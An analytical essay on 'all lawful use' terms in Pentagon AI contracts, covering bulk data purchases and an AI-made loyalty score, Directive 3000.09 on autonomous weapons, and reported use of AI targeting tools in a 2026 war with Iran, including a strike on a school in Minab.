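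The broader suspicion about official vocabulary has better evidence. For nearly a decade, the NSA based the phone records program that Edward Snowden exposed on a law covering records "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations. The ACLU and CDT explain that the government had secretly decided that practically all call records were relevant because a few might be useful later. Government lawyers could argue in the same way for giving a model every record an agency can buy, because AI might find a hidden pattern.

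The post claims that agencies "can do whatever they want" with purchased data, and that the main enforceable exception is some phone location data protected by *Carpenter*. This overstates what *Carpenter* had settled, since the government denies that the ruling applies to purchases at all. But "whatever they want" is also too strong, because the Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids federal agencies to keep records of how Americans exercise their First Amendment rights, wherever the information came from.

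A secret legal opinion can keep a program running until someone outside the executive branch finds out about it. This is more accurate than the suggestion that whatever the president thinks is legal may in some cases be legal. After September 11, Justice Department lawyers approved warrantless wiretapping in secret memos, and the program went ahead as though it were lawful. When the memos became public years later, other lawyers widely rejected their reasoning. Under an "all lawful use" contract, a vendor's model could have been used in the program.

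The post, like Anthropic, describes scale and cost as the main restraint on bulk analysis before AI. In its example, an agency searches millions of messages for a dissident's name and misses any that leave the name out. A language model can recognize whom a message is about even if it doesn't name them.

About 2,000 analysts would need a year to spend five minutes on each of 50 million people. If a model instead read 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text) about each person, at a dollar per million tokens, the job would cost $500,000.

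Cost mainly limited how much of its data an agency could examine closely, and AI has removed most of that limit. Cost did not stop the NSA from collecting the country's phone records long before language models existed. That program ended when Congress prohibited it after Snowden's leak.

### A loyalty score for 50 million people

The post's example of what AI makes possible is a "presumed loyalty" score for each citizen. Suppose the DIA buys a year of location and advertising records from 50 million American phones and asks an AI model to rate how loyal each phone's owner is to the government. Suppose also that its contract for the model permits all lawful use and, unlike OpenAI's, has no clause on surveillance.

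The first step is buying the data. The Stored Communications Act does not apply to the purchase because the seller is a broker, and the Pentagon holds that FISA doesn't either. The manual requires a reasonable belief that the data is necessary for a department function, which the agency could meet by arguing that the data might include foreign spies. After *Chatrie*, the Fourth Amendment may forbid buying the location records without a warrant, but that is unsettled, and a court's ruling on the advertising records is harder to predict.

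Any of the 50 million owners who sued over the purchase would have to show that the agency had bought their own records, which would be hard because the agency would keep its purchases secret. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was intercepting their messages or was certain to do so.

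The records identify each phone by an advertising ID, so the model next has to link the phones to names. It finds the address where a phone is most nights and matches that address to a resident. Under the policy in its 2021 memo, the DIA would need approval from its own officials to search the American location data. Immigration and Customs Enforcement argues that data tied to advertising IDs raises no Fourth Amendment concern. Laperruque and Ringrose call this argument spurious because a buyer can work out whose phone it is. A federal appeals court observed in 2021 that a few points of someone's location history are almost always enough to identify them. The phones' owners could again sue in principle, but nothing in this step would alert them to a reason to do so.

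The model then produces the scores, lowering a rating for attending a protest or reading certain news sites and raising it for visiting a military museum. This step creates the agency's most serious legal problem, because the Privacy Act allows records of First Amendment activity only if a statute or the person concerned authorizes them, or if they fall within an authorized law enforcement activity. A score based on protests and reading habits looks like such a record, so Astral Codex Ten was too quick to describe this as "currently a 'lawful use'".

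The agency's lawyers might reply that the score measures the risk of espionage and falls under the law enforcement exception. Those same lawyers would be the first to decide whether that was correct. The Privacy Act lets people sue over violations that harm them, but someone with a low score would have to learn of the score and show that it had harmed them.

The scores would also be wrong about most of the people they flagged. Suppose one person in 10,000 is working against the government and the model classifies 99 percent of people correctly. It would flag about 5,000 of them along with 500,000 innocent people. Investigators have trusted narrower systems too much. According to the ACLU and CDT, police in the United States are publicly known to have wrongfully arrested at least 12 people after facial recognition software misidentified them.

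People would have a better chance in court once the government acted on the scores. An employee who lost a federal job because of a low score could claim retaliation for protected speech. A criminal defendant could ask a judge to exclude evidence, as Chatrie did. But both would need to know where the case against them had started. In a practice called "parallel construction", agents create a second trail of evidence to hide the first. In civil suits over surveillance, the government can also argue that the case would expose state secrets, as it did to defeat the Wikimedia Foundation's suit against the NSA.

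The vendor had agreed only to lawful uses, so it might have a claim against the Pentagon if the scoring was illegal. But it might never find out about scoring done on a classified network.

### The case that existing law is enough

Defenders of the standard think this scenario leaves out the many people and institutions that would obstruct it. OpenAI wrote in its FAQ that existing laws "heavily restrict" the Pentagon from domestic surveillance. Pentagon officials say they do not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Emil Michael said in February that spying on Americans' communications, including through commercial collection, would be unlawful.

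Oversight has also sometimes worked. When the Bush administration collected phone and internet records without warrants, Justice Department officials threatened to resign, and the program later moved under the FISA court's supervision. Inspectors general and members of both parties have repeatedly identified abuses of incidental collection, as even Astral Codex Ten acknowledges. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), a federal appeals court ruled that the law allowing the government to collect "relevant" records had never authorized the NSA's phone program.

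Searches of Section 702 data for information about Americans are another example. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reports that the FBI made 119,383 of these searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. The 2025 total was about a third higher than the 2024 total. In 2024 Congress wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures for these searches into law. Officials say strict new limits could be dangerous, and the government credits Section 702 with contributing to more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing.

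These are good reasons to doubt that the Pentagon could run a loyalty program for long without anyone objecting. Even if AI did the analysis, people would still have to buy the data, set up the model and approve the searches, and any of them might report the program to an inspector general as a violation of the Privacy Act.

The checks are much weaker against bulk analysis that doesn't rate people's politics. Privacy officers and inspectors general mostly check whether an agency followed its rules, and the Pentagon's rules permit buying Americans' data. The FISA court reviews Section 702 every year, but no court approves data purchases in advance. The appeals court ruled on the phone program only after Snowden exposed it. Laperruque and Ringrose expect a challenge to data purchases to take years, even if someone finds a program to challenge, and they think Congress could act faster by passing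 a bill against the purchases.

Michael's statement is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's earlier legal position. In a December 2023 letter to Wyden, Ronald Moultrie, then the under secretary for intelligence, confirmed that the department's intelligence agencies buy location data from phones in the United States. He took the view that *Carpenter* did not require a court order for commercially available data. Michael may have been talking only about the content of communications, in which case the Pentagon could still buy location records. If he meant that buying Americans' data in bulk is also unlawful, the Pentagon could write that into its intelligence manual with only the attorney general's approval.

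## Autonomous weapons under the standard

Neither US statute nor Pentagon policy bans autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of Congress, corrects "a number of news reports" that claim otherwise. Directive 3000.09 contains the rules for developing and using these weapons, and Congress has added a few reporting requirements. The law of war and other general law on the use of force also apply. A vendor that accepts "all lawful use" without further conditions has therefore agreed to let its AI be used in autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon writes the main rules for them.

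### The definitions in Directive 3000.09

Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* in 2012. The current version took effect on January 25, 2023. It classifies weapons by what people do while using them, regardless of how sophisticated the machinery is.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. The directive's glossary defines an operator as a person. If someone is watching the weapon and can stop it, the directive calls it "operator-supervised" but still counts it as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A missile that homes in on the ship a pilot chose is semi-autonomous, even though nobody steers it after launch.

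An operator can also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but every tank of a certain model would be too broad a group. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones search the area for single tanks that may have belonged to the formation, the definition doesn't settle whether a person has selected the targets.

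The military can run a drone as semi-autonomous even if it could work alone, so the drone's engineering doesn't settle its classification. Just Security notes that Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission by themselves, but that an operator makes the final decision to attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. Under the directive, a commander needs specific approval to run such a drone as autonomous.

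The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines or anything that isn't a weapon system. Software that suggests targets to an officer, who then decides, is not an autonomous weapon, and the military seems to have used frontier models this way so far. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says Claude and ChatGPT can help troops identify likely targets in conflicts like the war in Iran. In April, the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) said the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.

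### Human judgment and the senior review

The directive requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force, but it doesn't define "appropriate". A 2018 US government paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, calls it "a flexible term" whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

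Human judgment is also a looser requirement than human control. A person has to assess the situation and decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which can then operate by itself. A Pentagon official told NOTUS in June that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". Most specialists use that phrase to mean that a person selects each target or target group, but the directive permits weapons that operate without a person doing so.

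The military must also test each weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy trying to defeat it. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and have clear procedures for switching its functions off.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials at two stages. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. They check the design, the plans for testing, the risks to people and things that aren't targets, and a preliminary legal review. Before the military fields the weapon, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering in the review.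 The officials then check test results, operator training and a completed legal review. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment can send it through both stages again.

The directive exempts four groups of weapons from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect bases or crewed vehicles and ships from sudden or massed attacks
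- supervised autonomous weapons that protect the military's own uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The two defensive exemptions apply only to weapons that target equipment, such as incoming missiles, and not people. The missile defense that Amodei and Michael argued about would probably qualify if a person could intervene. Exempt weapons still have to go through testing and meet the human-judgment requirement.

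In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the testing or human-judgment requirements. *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, part of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, requires the secretary to tell the congressional defense committees about any waiver within 30 days. The notice must include the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. Earlier laws require the Pentagon to notify Congress of changes to the directive and to report annually, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. None of these laws requires the Pentagon to get Congress's consent.

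The January memorandum may have created another way around the directive. Its Barrier Removal Board can waive "non-statutory requirements", and the directive is not a statute. A literal reading would let the board waive even the testing requirements that the deputy secretary cannot waive. The Pentagon might then argue that it had not issued a waiver "under" the directive and so had nothing to report. This is only a possible reading, and the board is not known to have acted on it. The Department of War put Michael's office in charge of setting up the board, and Michael is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development.

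### The argument that the directive constrains nothing

The Astral Codex Ten guest post on OpenAI's contract argues that the Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons "don't impose meaningful constraints". The main requirement depends on the undefined word "appropriate", and the organization that interprets it also wants to use the weapons. The Pentagon could also rewrite the directive if it got in the way.

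The post does not support a ban on autonomous weapons. It predicts that the United States will need many of them, especially if other countries build them. One of its two reasons for keeping people involved is reliability, because an AI system might make a lethal mistake that no human would make.

Their other reason, which they consider more important, is that soldiers can refuse orders. A leader who tells troops to fire on protesters or help with a coup has to worry that they will refuse, or even arrest whoever gave the order. Robots that always obey would remove that worry. The paper argues that AI companies should avoid contracts that could require them to build weapons without some safeguard comparable to a soldier's judgment and respect for the Constitution.

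These two reasons call for different remedies. Better engineering could make a drone more reliable than a tired 20-year-old with a rifle, but the other concern is that a would-be dictator could have drones that carry out every order perfectly. The directive mostly deals with reliability. It preserves the judgment of "commanders and operators", but a commander could give the unlawful order, and a single operator might launch hundreds of drones, which leaves far fewer people in a position to refuse.

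Human approval doesn't guarantee reliability either, because an officer may not notice that the information about a target is wrong. Early in the war in Iran, according to NOTUS, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that it had labeled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data.

### What the review and the law of war add

Defenders of the directive can point out that much of it doesn't depend on the word "appropriate". Testers can measure whether a drone stayed inside its assigned area, and lawyers have to review the weapon before anyone fields it. The vague wording also has a purpose. A ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile can't exercise the same judgment as a unit looking for one vehicle in a city, so any fixed level of human involvement would be wrong for one of them.

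But the review doesn't rule out any type of weapon. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who led the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The revision added a flowchart and a working group to advise the reviewers, but no major new limits. Outsiders also can't easily judge how strict the reviewers are. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons.

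The Pentagon's operational testing office oversees the standards for realistic testing under the directive. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

Some autonomous weapons have been in use for decades without causing much alarm. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, finds and attacks enemy radars by itself. Astral Codex Ten accepts that some missile defenses on Navy ships are "clearly appropriate" as fully autonomous weapons. These cases are a good argument against a blanket ban, and against a vendor's limit that makes no exception for defense. They are less relevant to a drone that hunts people, because a missile defense shoots at objects that are fairly easy to recognize, and there is no need for a sailor who can refuse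 to shoot down an incoming missile.

The law of war also applies whatever the directive says. Without the directive, attacking civilians would still be illegal, and commanders would still have to answer for unlawful strikes. However, the US government doesn't read the law of war as requiring a person to choose each target, since the directive both requires compliance with that law and permits autonomous weapons. The law of war governs armed conflict, so it would not normally cover an order to fire on protesters at home. That order would violate other laws, but stopping it in time might depend on soldiers refusing to obey.

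The guest post is nearly right that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive whenever it likes. The Pentagon doesn't need permission, but it must notify the defense committees of each change within 30 days and explain its reasons. The notice requirement doesn't let Congress block a change.

### The order to update the directive

The published text of Hegseth's January Department of War memorandum does not mention Directive 3000.09 or human judgment. It therefore does not support the claim in Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* that the memorandum "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgment. The memorandum's classified annex could remove it, but in June the White House and the Pentagon both still referred to the directive as existing policy.

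Human Rights Watch may have been thinking of the memorandum's general push for speed, or of its instruction to bring existing AI guidance into line. That instruction could weaken the directive indirectly, because the directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's AI ethics principles and the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. If the Pentagon loosened either, it would relax the standards for weapons without editing the directive, and arguably without having to notify Congress.

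President Trump ordered a revision on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The new version must follow the memorandum's policy of eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and its requirement that military AI be controllable, defined as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. An official could use the deployment policy to justify shortening the senior review, or the control requirement to justify keeping most of it. The memorandum gives no instructions about the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

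A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, wrote to Hegseth to object to a rushed revision. Gallego (2026) was mainly worried about American troops and alliances. Weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire or kill civilians in a country that hosts US forces, and that country might then close its bases or airspace. An adversary who understood this might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident.

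Gallego asked Hegseth to answer six questions by June 26. They covered protection against friendly fire and enemy manipulation, what allies had been told about weapons on their territory, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He told NOTUS that taking people out of these decisions would make it easier to kill and therefore easier to go to war. About a week after sending the letter, he had not received a reply.

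Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS that he had helped draft the 2023 text so that it could adapt to new technology, and that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. That trust is reasonable, because commanders don't want drones that might attack their own troops, but it only addresses the concern about reliability. Horowitz also thought it would be useful for Congress to write the human role in the use of force into law, which the Senate's defense bill would partly do.

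Hegseth does not appear to have published a new directive by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 version is still the latest public text. The department is preparing to use many more of these weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants a new command, which will unite its scattered drone programs, to begin operating by October 1, 2027.

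### A drone that takes orders from a data center

An armed drone circles above a road in enemy territory and sends video to a large AI model in a data center thousands of miles away. The model decides which vehicles are military, chooses one and sends the drone a command to destroy it. An officer chose the road and a two-hour window for the mission, but no person chooses the vehicle.

Under the 2023 directive, this is an autonomous weapon system because the model selects the target and the drone engages it without further intervention by an operator. The model can't count as the operator, because an operator is a person. The distance between the drone and the computer doesn't matter, so OpenAI's cloud-only rule would not keep its model out of an autonomous weapon as the Pentagon defines one.

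The directive doesn't explicitly address a model that directs a drone, so a program manager who wanted to avoid the review might argue that the drone only follows instructions and that the model is planning software, not part of a weapon. This argument seems weak, because the drone would still be attacking targets that no operator had selected, so it could not be semi-autonomous. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that people still apply the definition to the drone or munition even though the decision to strike increasingly comes from software, and that the update should explicitly cover that software. Just Security also finds it unclear where AI agents that plan and carry out operations fit.

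None of the exemptions would apply, because the drone is hunting vehicles, not defending anything. If it began as an ordinary remotely piloted drone, connecting it to the model would be a modification that requires the senior review. The vice chairman and the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering would have to approve the project before formal development. They would check, among other things, what the drone does if the enemy jams its link to the data center. After testing, the second group of officials would have to approve it for use, unless the deputy secretary had granted a waiver.

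The directive calls for technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. This part of the test could be especially difficult because nobody can yet fully explain why a large model picks one truck over another. Reviewers would have to decide how much of an explanation is enough.

Updates would cause another problem, given Hegseth's 30-day target for deploying new models. Each new version would need enough testing to show that the drone's critical safety features still worked. If the new version's algorithms differed substantially from what the officials had approved, the drone would need both senior approvals again. The Pentagon seems unlikely to manage that in 30 days without waiving a requirement.

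If an officer had to approve each vehicle before the drone attacked, the system would be semi-autonomous and would not need the senior review. If the officer only watched the video and could call off an attack, the system would be operator-supervised but still autonomous, and it would need every approval.

The model's vendor would have no vote in these approvals. Even the working group that advises the reviewers consists entirely of government employees and service members. Once the officials had approved the drone, a vendor that had accepted "all lawful use" would have little basis to object. If a commander skipped the approvals, the vendor could complain that the Pentagon had violated its own policy, but the Pentagon might answer that breaking an internal policy doesn't make a use unlawful.

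OpenAI's contract refers to Pentagon policy, but its weapons clause applies only where law or policy "requires human control". The 2023 directive requires appropriate human judgment, which the US government distinguishes from control. The Pentagon could therefore argue that the clause doesn't cover this drone even under the current directive.

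## The objection from human rights and humanitarian law

Human rights consultants Dunstan Allison-Hope and Iain Levine (2026) object to using the law as the limit, whereas most critics of "all lawful use" accept that limit and object to the Pentagon interpreting it. In *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of ‘All Lawful Use’*, they grant that the standard sounds reasonable, since governments are supposed to serve the public and technology founders are not. But they argue, in three steps, that companies should not have to accept it.

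A country's laws can permit what international human rights standards forbid. In the United States, critics point to the lack of a federal privacy law and to Section 702, the foreign surveillance program that also collects Americans' messages. A government can also signal that it doesn't intend to obey its own laws, and a promise of lawful use then offers little protection. A company that accepts the standard from the U.S. government will also find it harder to resist governments elsewhere that are more likely to violate people's rights.

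Allison-Hope and Levine want companies to measure government requests against international human rights law and international humanitarian law. They consider these more durable than "ethics" or "democratic values", which each company and government can define for itself.

### What the UN Guiding Principles ask of a vendor

The method they recommend comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, 31 principles for states and companies that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. As Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) summarizes them, a company should avoid causing or contributing to abuses, address risks directly linked to its business relationships, and take extra care in conflict zones. If local law conflicts with human rights, the company should "seek ways to honor" those rights as far as circumstances allow and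 be able to show that it tried.

Before signing a contract, a vendor selling a model for use in targeting would ask who could get hurt and how. One foreseeable risk is that officers approve the model's suggestions without checking them. The vendor could ask for contract terms on human review and record-keeping, or train the model to flag outdated information. It would keep reassessing the risk after the sale. If the risk stayed serious and the customer refused to make changes, the vendor should, under the Principles, consider ending the relationship. Allison-Hope and Levine stress that this responsibility extends to training and to restricting what a product can do, so they want technical limits as well as contractual ones. Hegseth's January memorandum seems to rule out both kinds of limit.

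The Principles are not legally binding. No court enforces them, and their key word is "should". The Tech Justice Law Project's *Brief of Amici Curiae Human Rights and Technology Justice Organizations* (2026), filed in Anthropic's lawsuit, therefore overstates the law when it describes compliance with human rights law as Anthropic's "obligation", whatever any government thinks. But a vendor can still choose to follow the Principles by turning down a contract, because no statute ordinarily requires an AI company to sell to the Pentagon.

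The Principles' vagueness is a bigger weakness. They describe a process and don't list forbidden military uses, so two companies could honestly assess the same targeting system and reach opposite conclusions. Officials who found Anthropic's two limits full of gray areas would object even more to the Principles.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law, or the law of war, is more specific. An officer who wants to bomb a radar station next to an apartment building has to satisfy three of its rules.

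Distinction requires the officer to attack only military targets, which include the radar but not the apartments. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the officer expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Destroying a radar that guides missiles might justify some harm to the neighbors, but destroying a broken antenna would not justify killing a building full of families. Precautions require the officer to do everything feasible to verify the target and reduce the harm, for example by checking recent photographs, choosing a smaller bomb or attacking when the residents are out. "Feasible" means practically possible given the circumstances at the time, including military ones.

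The same rules apply when a machine suggests the target. Human Rights Watch argues that they require real judgment, so the officer needs enough time, information and training to exercise it. It also argues that a military can't adopt a fast AI system, leave its officers too little time to check targets, and then claim that checking wasn't feasible. No treaty states this explicitly, but it is a sensible reading of "feasible", because otherwise an army could reduce its legal duties by buying faster software.

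### Whether "lawful" already includes international law

American law already includes most of the law of war. The United States has ratified the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, and the Constitution makes ratified treaties part of the supreme law of the land. The War Crimes Act of 1996 makes grave breaches of the conventions a federal crime, including willful killing and extensive destruction without military necessity. It also covers parts of the 1907 Hague rules, such as the ban on bombarding undefended towns. Pentagon policy requires troops to follow the law of war in every armed conflict. A commander who used Claude to plan a deliberate attack on civilians would violate both American law and any contract limited to lawful use.

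US law doesn't fully match international humanitarian law. The most detailed rules on proportionality and precautions are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which the United States signed but never ratified. The United States accepts many of the same duties as customary law, the unwritten rules that states treat as binding, but it relies on its own reading of them. In *The Paquete Habana* (1900), the Supreme Court called international law "part of our law" but told courts to turn to custom only where no treaty, statute, executive act or judicial decision controls. An officer who carelessly fails to check a target may violate the duty of precautions without committing any crime listed in the War Crimes Act.

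In 1992 the United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects everyone, including foreigners, from arbitrary interference with their privacy. But the Senate declared the covenant's main articles "not self-executing", so nobody can enforce them in an American court unless Congress passes a law allowing it. The US government has also long maintained that the covenant protects only people on American territory, though the UN committee that monitors the covenant disagrees.

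A Pentagon lawyer deciding whether domestic surveillance is lawful will therefore look to the Fourth Amendment and FISA. The published surveillance clause of OpenAI's contract names only American legal authorities. Even less of this law applies to surveillance abroad. If an agency used a model to read the messages of every adult in a foreign city, the UN committee might well find a violation of the covenant, but the Pentagon could still call it a lawful use. Anthropic's limit, which covered only Americans, would not have prevented it either.

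Allison-Hope and Levine are right that a use can be lawful under American law and still fall short of international human rights standards, particularly on foreigners' privacy. Both of their examples from American law concern surveillance. Their claim is much weaker for the law of war, because the United States has accepted most of those rules. The problem there is that the Pentagon is usually the first to judge its own compliance.

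### What AI did in the Iran war

US and Israeli forces began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026, the day after Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. The model was still running inside Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform.

Officials have confirmed that Maven identified high-priority targets and helped choose the weapons, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Foreign Policy In Focus's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) cites Reuters as reporting that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes. Lyngaas's CNN report, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, includes remarks by Michael Kurilla, a retired general who led the 2025 bombing of Iran. Kurilla said he had helped build a system that could attack more than a thousand targets a day, and that his successor was now using it.

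Claude's part in this is less clear. The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used the model for intelligence assessments, "target identification" and simulated battles, as quoted in Olson (2026), *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* Sources told Lyngaas that tools like Claude flagged potential targets for commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But a source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News for *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* that Claude did not draw up target lists.

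These accounts may describe the same work. If an analyst gives Claude a list of sites and asks which ones matter most, people might disagree about whether Claude is suggesting targets. Defense One (2026) also points out that Claude was only one component of Maven, so a target that came out of Maven did not necessarily come from Claude. Neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic has published the prompts and outputs that would settle the question.

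Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility for using AI lawfully rests with the operator and the chain of command, not the software. That matches the law, which holds commanders responsible but sets no explicit limit on where they may use AI in choosing targets. Whether a human decision is more than a formality depends on how long officers spent on each target and what they checked, but neither Hegseth nor the official gave those details.

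### The strike on a school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. Other reports put the toll at 175 or more. In a July letter to Hegseth, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote that such a toll would make this the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

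The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reported, citing officials, that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. As of June, according to Airwars, the US government had not formally admitted harming civilians, though it had said the attack "correlated" with US strikes on a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, but an official told CNN that the failures went back years and needed more examination.

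The cause of the mistake is known only from news reports, and those accounts have changed. In March, former military officials and others blamed people for the strike, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but targeting staff missed the analyst's note because their computer systems weren't connected.

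In September, Bloomberg described an internal Pentagon review that attributed a larger role in the strike to AI. The fullest summary is *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter whose headline goes well beyond the findings it lists. Investigators identified outdated intelligence, cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and overreliance on Maven. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. By 2018 satellite images showed a soccer pitch and playground markings, but US databases still listed the site as military. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence like this, but it didn't. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon said the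 incident was still under investigation.

No public evidence shows that Claude suggested the school as a target. Bloomberg reported that a review had found overreliance on Maven, but the Pentagon had not released the review at the time. The finding about outdated data is better supported, because the preliminary inquiry and the later reporting agree on it.

Whether the strike was illegal is a separate question. Gary Corn, a former senior military lawyer, told Lyngaas that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system involved. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. That seems right if the reports are accurate, because a school is a fixed site and someone could have checked a recent photograph before the war began. However, a war crime generally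 requires intent or recklessness, and the public evidence points to negligence.

### The allegation of war crimes

Human rights groups had filed a brief in Anthropic's lawsuit by late March, and five organizations filed another on June 24, supporting neither side. They asked the judge to remind both Anthropic and the Pentagon that the laws of war bind them.

In the June brief, the Tech Justice Law Project and its partners allege that the Pentagon used Claude to shorten the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, until officers had "mere seconds" to evaluate each target. They argue that nobody can assess distinction, proportionality and necessity in that time, so every strike an officer approves this way violates the law. They add that Anthropic could be complicit, and that its staff might face prosecution abroad because any country may try certain grave crimes.

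The brief offers little direct evidence of how long American officers took to review targets. Its most specific figures come from Israel's war in Gaza. Human Rights Watch cites reporting by +972 Magazine that Israeli intelligence officers spent about 20 seconds on each person nominated by a system called Lavender, often checking only that the target was male. For Iran, the brief relies on news reports in which experts worried about speed. The number of strikes doesn't establish how long each review took either. One team reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each, but 20 teams would have almost half an hour, and staff could have vetted many sites long before the war.

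The groups also argue more generally that careful checking would use up most of the time AI saves, so a military that gains speed from AI must have decided not to check. This would be a serious problem if all the saved time came out of legal review, but some of it comes from clerical work, which can be cut without reducing that review. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said staff used to move possible targets by hand between eight or nine separate systems before Maven combined them.

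Their concern about passive reviewers has better support. They cite a study in which 39 of 40 participants followed faulty automated recommendations they could have checked. An officer with half an hour to review a recommendation might still accept it without checking.

Complicity is the hardest part of the allegation to assess. The lawyer Efthimia Bechrakis notes in *Code of War* that courts did not develop doctrines like aiding and abetting for decisions spread across so many designers, operators and commanders. The groups suggest that a permissive usage policy could count as evidence against a vendor. A vendor that accepted "all lawful use" would answer that it never permitted crimes, but that answer would be less convincing if it kept supplying the model after learning of them.

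### Batt's criticism of Anthropic's two limits

Madeline Batt, a legal fellow at the Tech Justice Law Project, thinks the argument over Anthropic's limits is a distraction. Batt (2026) argues in *The Problem with AI in War is Much Bigger Than Anthropic’s Fight* that the limits would "utterly fail to contain the technology's human cost" even if the Pentagon had agreed to them. Anthropic's weapons limit doesn't apply if Claude recommends a building as a target and an officer approves it a few seconds later, because a human was involved.

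Her allegation that the United States is committing war crimes with Claude, which her organization also makes in court, remains unproven. Her criticism of the limits doesn't depend on that allegation, and it also applies to Directive 3000.09. Amodei has more or less confirmed the criticism. In an interview about the Minab strike, he said that "we don't know exactly how these models were used" but that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, according to The Next Web (2026). He said the principle was that "a human makes the final decision".

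A limit that met Batt's objection would have to regulate the review itself. Anthropic could, for example, have prohibited strikes on targets Claude had suggested unless an officer first looked at recent images of the site. But it could not have known whether officers complied, and Michael's complaint about an approval role would have been more justified.

One general reply to the Guiding Principles is that companies know very little about classified operations, as Amodei's answer illustrates. A vendor that tried to judge individual strikes would be guessing. To follow the Principles, though, a vendor mostly has to consider the foreseeable risks before selling and while the contract runs, which is easier. Some of those risks were public. Hegseth wrote in his January memorandum that "speed wins", and news outlets had reported the cuts to civilian protection. A vendor could have drawn conclusions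 from both without knowing any target's location.

Batt argues that neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon should decide what is safe and lawful. She wants the existing law of war enforced, rather than better limits written by Anthropic. Her argument leaves open who would enforce that law during a war, when most of the evidence is classified.

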